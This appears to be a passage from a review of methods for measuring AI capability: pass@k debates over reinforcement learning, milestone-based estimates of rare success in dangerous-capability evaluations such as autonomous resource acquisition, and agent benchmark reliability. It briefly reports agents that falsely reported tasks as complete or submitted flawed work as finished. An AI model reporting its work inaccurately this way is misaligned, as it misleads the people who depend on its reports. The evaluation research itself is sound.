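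One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 competition-style maths problems. The table shows its results on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

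Pass@1 on new problems almost tripled, so occasional success did predict a gain. But pass@1 ended at 28%, far below the 69% of problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. After step 150, the model kept improving on its training problems but hardly improved on new ones.

The base models' rare successes probably aren't lucky guesses. On GSM8K, the school-maths benchmark, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 problems that it solved in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the problems, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning.

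Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, reviews the dispute over whether training extends a model's abilities, and tests the statistics behind it. In one reply, Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model called ProRL, argued that longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. Yang compares ProRL and other trained models with their base models.

| Trained model | Change at k = 1, in points | Base model overtakes at | Change at k = 128, in points | Crossing clearly more than chance? |
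|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B | +14.5 | k = 25 | −2.5 | barely |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 14B | +14.3 | k = 34 | −1.7 | no |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 32B | +14.8 | k = 34 | −2.1 | no |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | k = 22 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | k = 25 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | not by k = 128 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | k = 15 | −0.1 | no |

The SimpleRL-Zoo models, which Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, answered a mixture of 1,000 maths problems. The other four answered 1,060 competition problems with a much higher limit on response length. That limit can change the result because base models tend to write longer answers, so a low limit cuts off more of their answers. On one set of 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR showed no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens but a clear one at 32,000.

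Training therefore does make some small models worse than their base models when many attempts are allowed (high k), but these losses are much smaller than the gains on the first attempt. The ProRL model also falls below its base model at high k, so prolonged training did not prevent a loss on competition maths. This result doesn't show whether prolonged training extended the model's abilities on other kinds of task.

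Training also affected individual problems very differently. The base model for ProRL solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, in 14 of 128 attempts (11%). After RL, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts (82%) and never solved the other.

When a trained model no longer solved a problem, it usually repeated one wrong answer. Yang's explanation is that RL can make a wrong answer more likely if most of the base model's errors already lead to it. Such problems made up only about 3% of the competition set for ProRL and DeepScaleR, but excluding them removed the crossing. On average, RL improved performance on hard problems.

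Yang also trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems. The base model overtook four versions trained with GRPO at between 178 and 234 attempts per problem. One of these versions gained 23 points on the first attempt, compared with 12 for a version trained on worked solutions. But after 4,096 attempts, the version trained on worked solutions still solved 24 more problems than the base model, while the GRPO versions solved 10 to 17 fewer.

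*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that more questions lost a verified success after RL than gained one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, where RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that RL "finds essentially no problems it couldn't" solve before. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a drop in pass@64 equal to one problem in thirty.

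A higher pass@1 is useful even if the model can't solve anything new, so the dispute matters most for forecasts about tasks that no model has completed yet.

### Learning to combine known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that already has the individual skills can learn to combine them. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels. The functions had meaningless names, such as "func_16", that gave no clue to what they did. In a second stage, the researchers hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways. They reserved some of the functions for testing, so none of the copies had been trained to combine those.

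After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems. By the product rule, it should have solved about 81% of problems that apply one function to the output of another, but it solved fewer than 25% of them, and almost none with three functions. After RL on two-function problems, it solved 64% of new two-function problems, about 30% of those with three functions and 15% of those with four, although it had never trained on more than two.

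Both the training method and the training problems mattered. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model generates solutions and then learns to imitate the correct ones. Training this way on the same two-function problems produced only 15% success on problems with two functions and at most 2.6% on problems with three.

The researchers then tested for transfer to Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned only the basic skills for both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Adding RL on single string functions raised this to 20%, and adding RL that included two-function problems raised it to 35%, without any RL on Countdown. A model that had practised combining string functions but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely. Combining skills appears to be partly a general ability, though it cannot replace the basic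 skills. The benefit also shrank quickly, with only about 6% of four-number puzzles solved.

On string problems with five functions, the model trained on combinations had an advantage of 4 points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used tasks on which the base models already did well given many attempts, so the models had little need to learn anything new from RL. They acknowledge that real tasks rarely divide into skills as neatly as their string functions do.

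In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on single rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that it had rarely solved before the reward training, even when given many more attempts.

Training on the subtasks alone seems to help much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often raised accuracy on separate maths skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required combining two skills. Gains may transfer more easily from combined tasks to individual skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

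Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on maths problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had first been trained on worked examples with two parts. Without them it made no progress, although it had every separate skill. The paper describes this result as in tension with the string experiment. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with two-part problems, some of which their model could already solve, while a model that starts with longer problems may almost never earn a reward.

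Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, are more sceptical of RL. In their experiments on writing programs, models learned from supervised examples to combine operations, but RL did not extend this to deeper combinations. A few examples that models could not solve with shortcuts worked better than ten times as many that they could.

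### From maths problems to agents

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied the pass@k test to an agent with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the agent solved 77 of 100 such questions before RL and 81 after. It solved five questions it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved, which Zhai and colleagues interpret as a real expansion of what the agent can do.

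Six questions are too few to support that interpretation. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 maths problems unrelated to the training, the same two models also differed on six, and each solved three that the other did not.

The comparison with imitation is more convincing. An agent trained on expert demonstrations for the same questions solved only 73. The RL agent solved nine questions that this agent missed, while the reverse was true of only one. But RL hardly changed success on the first attempt, so it did not turn occasional success into reliable success here. The task also involved only two searches, which makes it much shorter than a long project.

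### When occasional success predicts gains

Nearly all these experiments used tasks that a program could score at almost no cost. If an agent completes an eight-hour task in 1% of attempts, a developer needs an average of 800 hours of agent time to get one success. If experts must judge the results, they have to review about a hundred attempts to find it.

Rare successes also make errors in scoring more harmful. Suppose a checker accepts all correct work and 2% of wrong work. For a model that succeeds half the time, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the share is

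$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.02}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 66\%,$$

so most of the rewards go to failures, and training may make those failures more common.

A 1% success rate on maths problems with known answers, or on programs with thorough tests, is therefore fairly good evidence that a model will improve if developers train it on similar tasks. It is much weaker evidence for a research report or a business negotiation, where scoring is slow and people may disagree about what counts as success. Better automatic judges could extend training to more of these tasks, but they would need very low error rates when success is rare. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a judge would have to accept no more than about one in every 900 wrong attempts for 90% of the rewards to go to correct work.

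## Milestone tests checked against measured completion

When an agent completes a task in fewer than 1% of runs, evaluators, like developers who want to train it, have almost no successes to learn from. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities still need to know how rare success is. An agent that could acquire money and servers for itself once in 500 tries poses a different risk from one that could do so once in 50 million, but both would probably fail all of their first 100 tries.

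In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed estimating such rates with the *milestone method*, which measures how often an agent passes each part of a task and multiplies the results. Other researchers have checked the method on easier tasks by running the whole task many times and counting the successes.

### How the method works

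The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. One of the 2024 tasks was to set up a Bitcoin wallet, with milestones for downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. A person works out a correct solution in advance, and the agent then tries each milestone many times from a state in which all the earlier ones are complete. If $M_i$ means that the agent has passed milestone i, the estimated success rate for the whole task is

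$$P = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \cdots \times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1}).$$

This is the product rule with conditional rates. Estimating those rates normally requires runs in which the agent got every earlier step right. The milestone method doesn't have to wait for such runs because it starts the agent at the later steps.

Suppose that each of four milestones succeeds 10% of the time, so that the whole task succeeds once in 10,000 runs. A batch of 100 full runs would contain no success 99% of the time. About 90 of the runs would fail at the first milestone and reveal nothing about the other three. By contrast, 100 tries at each milestone would give about ten successes at each. With N tries per milestone, the standard error of the product, as a share of the true rate, is

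$$\sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{1-p_i}{N p_i}\right)-1},$$

which comes to 64% here. That is imprecise, but an evaluator would need about 24,000 full runs to do as well.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that splitting a task into milestones in this way never increases the variance of the estimate. The proof leaves out some small terms, but the result also holds with the full formula above.

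Engineers have long used the same idea to estimate the chance of rare failures. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a simulation that saves its state whenever a run gets one level closer to the failure, then starts several new runs from that state. Phuong and colleagues instead started their agents from human-written solutions, which may be quite unlike anything the agents would have produced.

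### Expert best-of-N

If the agent never passes some milestone, the estimate for that milestone rests on failures alone. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, *expert best-of-N*. Each time the agent has to act, the model generates N possible replies, and the software sorts them by the probability the model assigns to them. An expert chooses the first reply that seems likely to make progress. Choosing the reply in position i counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help. Converting the total back into a probability gives

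$$P \approx \prod_{j} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)},$$

where $i_j$ is the position of the reply chosen at step j.

In expert best-of-N, each step halves the estimate even if the expert always picks the first reply. One of Højmark and colleagues' tasks was to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on through eight milestones. GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded in 96% of runs, but the method's estimate was 0.4%, about one half to the eighth power. The estimates were too low on all ten of their tasks and had little relation to the measured rates. No formula for converting bits into probabilities could fully correct this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task increases the number of bits but hardly changes the chance of success.

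### Ten tasks measured both ways

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that involved running code, handling files and solving logic and maths problems. The paper describes the tasks as mainly from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, but its appendix marks only four as adapted from it. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo attempted the other four.

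The researchers ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. For milestones after the first, they started each attempt from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone. Their strict grading of the whole-task runs required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, and a correct final answer. A second grading counted only the final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Estimate from milestones (upper limit) | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
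|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% |
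| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% |

With strict grading, the estimates averaged 44%, close to the 46% measured in full runs, and only one task fell outside its 97.5% interval. This is limited evidence for multiplying subtask scores, because each try at a later milestone began with the full record of one of the agent's own successful runs, including the number of messages it had left. The product of rates measured this way equals the whole-task rate by the laws of probability, apart from sampling error. The result confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it does not test whether an agent does as well after its own work as after someone else's.

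The exception was the agent-script task, in which GPT-3.5-turbo had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of 100 tries passed the first milestone, all with poor work, so every try at the second milestone started from one of those seven. However, the measured rate of 1% comes from a single successful run. Even if the true rate were 0.3%, the estimate's upper limit, 100 runs would include at least one success about a quarter of the time.

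When only the final answer counted, the full runs averaged 58%. The estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the measured rate lay above the interval. Grading only the final answer could only raise the measured rate, because every run that passes the strict grading also passes this one. The experiment shows the size of the gap, which was 35 percentage points for the freon task and 40 for the scavenger hunt. For the marathon and Collatz tasks, the measured rate was less than two points above the interval's upper limit, well within the margin of error of 100 runs.

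The agents often reached the right answer without passing the milestones as planned. In one maths problem, the researchers expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. Models sometimes guessed the output of a long program without running it. One milestone had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier work could still pass it one time in 12 by guessing. In other cases, the agent solved a milestone but didn't submit its answer. The gap therefore comes partly from alternative routes and partly from luck or unsubmitted answers.

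Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, since each part depended on the one before. They expect larger errors on complex work. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often fix the bugs in several orders, but a fixed list of milestones covers only one.

This was a small study of short tasks, with models from 2024 and a limit of 30 messages per run. All but one of the tasks had a strict success rate of at least 20%, so the experiment provides little evidence of how accurate the method is when success is very rare, which is when evaluators need it.

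### What a failed attempt erases

Multiplying the milestone rates together estimates the chance of completing the whole task in one uninterrupted attempt. Someone who can keep trying needs a different figure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this figure depends strongly on what the agent loses when it fails.

Take a task with k milestones, each with a small success rate p, and an agent that can make B attempts. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a streak could start at almost any of the B attempts and has probability $p^k$ each time, so

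$$P \approx B\,p^k.$$

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about $B^k/k!$ ways to choose where they fall, so

$$P \approx \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}.$$

The second formula works only while Bp is small, but the difference between the two cases is even clearer when Bp is larger. With four milestones, 100 attempts and the same 10% success rate at each milestone in both cases, the agent completes the task about 0.9% of the time if failures erase everything and 99% of the time if it keeps its progress.

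This changes how reassuring a failed test is. In Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided tries at each of four milestones. From this, Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the task in a single run was less than one in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same results to ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

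If all four milestones have the same success rate p, forty failures in a row have probability $(1-p)^{40}$. That falls to 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so the record does not rule out rates up to that level. If failures erase all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which at 8.8% has a probability of about one in 16,600. The streak could start at B − 3 places in B attempts, so the risk of one stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A longer computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after failures, the risk stays below 1% for only ten attempts.

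More testing also helps much less if the agent keeps its progress, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' calculations for four milestones show.

| Failures recorded at each milestone | Attempts covered if failures erase all progress | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Increasing the number of tests from ten to twenty multiplies the first figure by 14 but does not quite double the second. If the agent can save its work, an evaluator would therefore need thousands of failed tests per milestone to rule out success over thousands of attempts.

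Many tasks fall between these two cases, because the agent can save its progress at some points but not others. With enough attempts, it will almost certainly get through the short stretches between save points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that evaluators should focus their tests on the longer stretches, where completion is still unlikely.

People who run agents on computer tasks can already sometimes choose to save the agents' progress. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that work through software tasks one milestone at a time to produce training examples. When an attempt passes a check, the system saves a copy of the workspace and the agent's notes on what it has done and what remains. Later attempts continue from that copy, and a final check covers the requirements of the whole task.

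### Whether prepared states resemble real ones

The limits of 169 and ten attempts hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and stress that the tests cannot check it, because the agent never has to reach the later milestones by itself. They also assume that the agent cannot skip a milestone or take another route, but Højmark and colleagues' agents often did.

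A step's measured success rate can be accurate on average but wrong for agents that have completed the earlier steps. Suppose that two steps of a task both work only on computers that run an old version of some program, and that 10% of computers do. An evaluator who tests each step on randomly chosen computers finds a success rate of 10% for each, and the product is 1%. But an agent that carries out both steps on the same computer succeeds 10% of the time, because the second step always works where the first one did. Lin and colleagues show that dependence between steps can also make the product too high, even when the estimate for each step is perfectly accurate.

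An agent may also do better in real use because it learns from earlier attempts. Perhaps more often, its conditional success rate is lower than the rate measured from a prepared state. A safety limit then still holds, because the agent is less capable than assumed, but the product of the measured rates overestimates how often the agent will finish the whole task.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) measured this effect by testing the last stage of an analysis, a statistical comparison, under different conditions. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, scored lower on this stage after carrying out the whole analysis than when they did it alone. Both scored much higher when the researchers replaced all the earlier results with correct ones. This removed Codex's shortfall, apart from noise, so flawed inputs explained its loss. Claude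 Code still scored lower than it had on the separate stage, which suggests that flawed inputs did not explain all of its loss.

The effect can be large even when the earlier work is nearly right. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five recent models attempt the same programming tasks both from a clean start and from work that another agent had wrongly submitted as complete. The models received the original request but no warning that anything was wrong. On one set of tasks, the inherited work typically passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, but starting from it lowered the models' success rates by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. On a second set, success rates fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points.

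In most of the failed runs on the first set, the model submitted work that failed exactly the same tests as the work it had inherited, although it could pass most of those tests from a clean start. The researchers conclude that the models used the inherited work to judge what remained to be done and did not check it properly against the request. A milestone check could easily miss flaws of this size. The evaluator would then record a pass and test the next milestone from a correct state, while in a real run the agent would continue from a flawed one.

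Every inherited state in the experiment was faulty by design, so the results measure how much harm hidden errors do, not how often they occur. The errors also came from other agents. An agent continuing its own work can review its earlier steps, which might help it find a mistake, but the running-total experiments showed that a record of past errors can also cause new ones.

The choice of starting state can substantially change the estimate for the whole task. In Højmark and colleagues' agent-script task, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3% when the researchers repeated the second milestone from a human-written solution instead of the agent's own work. The measured strict rate lay between the two, but it was based on only one success in 100 runs, which is too few to show which estimate was closer.

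### Failures before the step of interest

Full runs have the opposite weakness, because an agent may never reach the step an evaluator wants to measure. In Shao and colleagues' security tasks, for example, most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures came before it had found the information it was supposed to use later.

To separate such failures from later ones, the researchers choose a checkpoint in advance that marks the first moment when the agent could use the ability they want to test. They report how many runs reach the checkpoint and how many of those succeed. A run counts as reaching it only if the evidence appears in the run's record, for instance in a command's output, so an attempt to find the information is not enough.

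In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed four of five short versions of the task but only two of five long ones. It found the information in all five long runs, but three failed because they did not discover another route that only the long version required. Both runs that found that route used the information correctly. The completion rates alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model forgot the information over a longer run. A third task was designed to compare how agents respond when a method gives an unclear result twice, but none of the 20 runs tried the method a second time, so a final success rate for that task would not provide the intended comparison.

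Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had different weak points, which shows why both measurements matter. In runs where the message gave no useful help, the newer model found the information far more often (in 98.9% of runs) but completed the task less often (44.0%, compared with 64.4%). A milestone test of the first step would have made the newer model look much better, but a test of the later steps would have shown where it was weaker.

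An evaluator who sees only failed full runs may miss a skill the agent has for a later step, which would show if the agent got slightly better at an early step. Starting the agent from a prepared state can reveal that skill, even if the success rate from that state is a poor guide to how often the agent will use the skill successfully in a full run.

### Which way the product errs

The size of each bias depends on the task, but a simple example shows its direction. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones half the time when it starts from a prepared state, so the product of the four pass rates is 6.3%. The table changes one condition at a time.

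| Condition in real use | Chance of completing the task | The product is |
|---|---|---|
| Another route rescues a tenth of the runs that would have failed | 15.6% | too low |
| The agent keeps its progress and can make eight attempts | 64% | too low |
| The agent's own errors reduce its success rate at the last three milestones to 40% | 3.2% | too high |

An agent may find other routes and damage its own work on the same task, so the product is neither an upper nor a lower limit on its success rate. In a safety evaluation, overlooking other routes and saved progress is the more serious mistake, because it makes a dangerous agent look harmless. Damaged states matter more to a firm that wants to delegate work, because they make the agent less reliable than the firm would expect from its scores on prepared milestones.

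## Agent benchmarks that score both the parts and the whole

Many agent benchmarks let the agent attempt the whole task in one run and score the parts as well as the result. Each part's score therefore reflects the state the agent had produced by that point, including any damage from its earlier mistakes. Milestone tests, by contrast, start the agent partway through a task, from work that someone else may have prepared.

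### Runs that nearly succeed

In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 6,078 tasks for agents that work through the command line. After each run, a test program checks the files and settings the agent left behind. Tasks have 22.77 checks on average, and a run succeeds only if it passes all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 89.4% of the checks but succeeded in only 20.94% of completed runs (1,270 of 6,066).

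If the checks were independent and the model passed each one 89.4% of the time, a success rate of 20.94% would imply

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.2094}{\ln 0.894} \approx 14$$

checks per task. The real tasks have about 23, for which the product rule predicts a success rate of only 7.8%. The model therefore succeeded almost three times as often as the rule predicts from the average number of checks.

One likely reason is that failures cluster. A single error can make several checks fail at once, which leaves more runs with no failures. But differences in task size could produce much of the gap even without clustering. If half the tasks had 10 checks and half had 36, the average would still be 23, but independent checks would give 33% success on the small tasks, 2% on the large ones and 17% overall. Measuring how strongly the checks depend on each other would require results for each task, not just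 averages.

Among the failed runs, 54% missed only one or two checks. Typically, the agent had built the main file but entered a wrong value, ignored a constraint or left out a secondary file. This doesn't necessarily mean the model is close to reliable success, because the figure would be almost the same, 52%, if every task had 23 checks and their results were independent. When a model passes nine checks in ten, many of its failures will be near misses. As Shi and colleagues point out, the number of failed checks also doesn't measure how hard a run would be to repair, because one check may cover a critical requirement.

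### Office work and scientific papers

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 repetitive computer tasks, such as entering a pile of receipts into an expense report. It scored single fields, complete items (such as one receipt with every field right) and whole tasks. The best agent, GPT-5.4, got 68.29% of fields, 51.39% of items and 11.53% of whole tasks right. Five people who had not helped prepare the tasks completed 82.62% of them.

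The people got 88.38% of fields right, only 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.4, but completed seven times as many tasks. Their errors must have fallen mostly in a few tasks, while GPT-5.4 made at least one error in almost nine tasks out of ten. (One of the human figures is puzzling. The people got 80.52% of items right, slightly less than the share of tasks they completed, although one wrong item should fail a task. The paper doesn't explain this, but the two averages may weight the tasks differently.)

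Some of GPT-5.4's failures came from stopping too early. In one insurance claim, it entered two of the five supporting documents and then started the email that was supposed to accompany the claim. It typed the subject in the address field, attached nothing and never sent the message. Other agents mistook a notice that one invoice had gone through for confirmation that the whole job was done.

Wu and colleagues had Agent S2.5, running on GPT-5, split tasks made up of many similar items and pass each item to a fresh copy of itself. Its success rate on items fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one expense report, the first four copies worked correctly. The fifth deleted receipts that earlier copies had uploaded, looked for them in the wrong folder and reported failure. The sixth found a form with all the numbers filled in, assumed that it only had to upload a receipt, and reported success.

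Fresh calls worked well on the Towers of Hanoi because voting removed errors before the next call received the disk positions. In the expense report, each new copy started with the previous copy's mistakes and no record of how they had happened.

*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) could measure this kind of dependence directly. A simulated robot performs hospital chores, each with five subtasks that build on one another, and nobody resets the room between subtasks. In one chore, a card in the first picture names the forceps that the robot must leave in place. The model doesn't see that picture again, so it has to write the fact down for later. The researchers plan to retest the model separately on each subtask it failed in the chain, supplying any facts it should have carried forward, to compare isolated with conditional success. They have no data from these retests yet,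 and have made only one run for each combination of model, chore and starting position, which is too few to distinguish slips from missing skills.

Completion rates are low in scientific work too. In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce a key experiment from each of 93 published papers, in fields from antenna design to robotics. The agents had to use each field's own simulation software and submit a program that produced the results. The evaluators ran each program from scratch and graded only the results of that run, using weighted criteria (a median of 38 per task).

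A paper counted as fully reproduced if its weighted score was above 90%, which is less strict than whole-task success. Even so, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced only 13 papers (13.98%), with an average score of 59.08%. Seventy-one papers were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models under test, graded the criteria that required judgement.

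| Agent or group | Test | What the partial score counts | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | *FACET* | Automatic checks | 89.4% | 20.9% (every check) |
| GPT-5.4 | *OS-Marathon* | Fields | 68.3% | 11.5% (whole task) |
| GPT-5.4 | *OS-Marathon* | Items | 51.4% | 11.5% (whole task) |
| People | *OS-Marathon* | Fields | 88.4% | 82.6% (whole task) |
| GPT-6 Astra | *PaperBenchX* | Weighted criteria | 59.1% | 14.0% (score above 90%) |

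A partial score from one test or model isn't comparable to a full-completion score from another. Comparing GPT-5.4's 68% of fields with the human score of 83% of tasks, for example, would make the agent seem close to human performance.

### Random and repeated failures

A benchmark score from a single run per task doesn't show whether the agent would fail the same tasks again. Shi and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro three attempts at each of 100 tasks from their own collection, and did the same with five other collections of command-line tasks. The last column gives the share of tasks the model would solve at least once, $1-(1-p)^3$, if every task in a collection had the same chance p of success on each attempt.

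| Task collection | Checks per task | Success per attempt | Solved at least once in three | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 22.8 | 27% | 35% | 61% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 6.2 | 41% | 48% | 79% |
| Terminal-Lego | 16.6 | 47% | 49% | 85% |
| TerminalWorld | 4.0 | 57% | 82% | 92% |
| Tmax | 3.3 | 80% | 86% | 99% |
| Endless-Terminals | 5.5 | 83% | 87% | 99.5% |

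On most of these collections, extra attempts helped much less than they would have if failures were random. With the same model and agent software, they raised the share of tasks solved by only two percentage points on Terminal-Lego but by 25 on TerminalWorld. Whether failures repeat therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model.

Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any one task. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task and summarized the results as outcome consistency,

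$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where T is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task t. A task contributes 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, lists consistency scores for 15 agents. The least accurate agent solves only 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80, because it fails most tasks every time. Consistency alone is therefore a poor guide to which agent to trust.

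Together with accuracy, however, consistency shows how often failures repeat. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs that end differently is 5(1 − C)/8. Half of these pairs have the failure first. If A is the agent's accuracy, then after a failed run, another run on the same task fails with probability

$$1-\frac{5(1-C)}{16(1-A)}.$$

The table applies this formula to five agents on the tracker. If every task were equally hard, the probability of another failure would equal the overall failure rate in the last column.

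| Position on tracker | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of failing again after a failure | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.83 | 79% | 25% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.87 | 81% | 21% |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.55 | 72% | 50% |
| 13 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 82% | 47% |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.80 | 92% | 83% |

Across all 15 agents, the estimates range from 69% to 92%, so most failures were on tasks that the agent would probably fail again. The strongest agents also tended to repeat their successes, but the weakest did so less consistently. After a success, the top agent would fail another run of the same task about 7% of the time, and the bottom agent about 37%.

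These estimates are rough because the tracker combines results from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero wherever they could. At that setting, a model may make the same mistake five times, although it might avoid it in some runs at a higher temperature, so the figures could overstate how often failures repeat in ordinary use.

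An early version of the consistency measure mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a blog post about the first draft, gives scores of 30% to 75% for the 14 models tested by then. Because of the mistake, each score is the share of tasks on which every run ended the same way, so 25% to 70% of tasks had mixed results, depending on the model. Random failures were therefore common too, even if most failures on the current tracker are on tasks that the agent tends to fail.

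The newer models now in the tracker, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in the blog post that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms, and that a straight-line projection would put it at 100% in three years. They reject that projection because, like Karpathy, they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last.

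### Why more attempts do not fix a repeated failure

Retrying a task doesn't give a model a skill it lacks. It also rarely corrects a misreading, because each attempt normally starts with the same instructions, and a model that misread them once will probably do so again.

New information can help agents when repetition doesn't. Wu and colleagues recorded a person doing a few items of each task and let the agent look up the relevant step as it worked. With this help, Agent S2.5's success rate on items rose from 25.3% to 41.2%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 7.4% to 18.7%. The agents could evidently do much of the work but often lacked the procedure. A demonstration supplies both a plan and an interpretation of the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which the agents had been missing.

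Rewording the instructions tests more directly whether a model has misread them. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased instructions without changing their meaning, several models solved fewer tasks. The top agent on the Princeton University tracker kept only 84% of its original accuracy. A model that fails a task five times under one wording might therefore succeed under another, and vice versa. To find out whether a model lacks a skill, an evaluator should vary the instructions as well as repeat the run.

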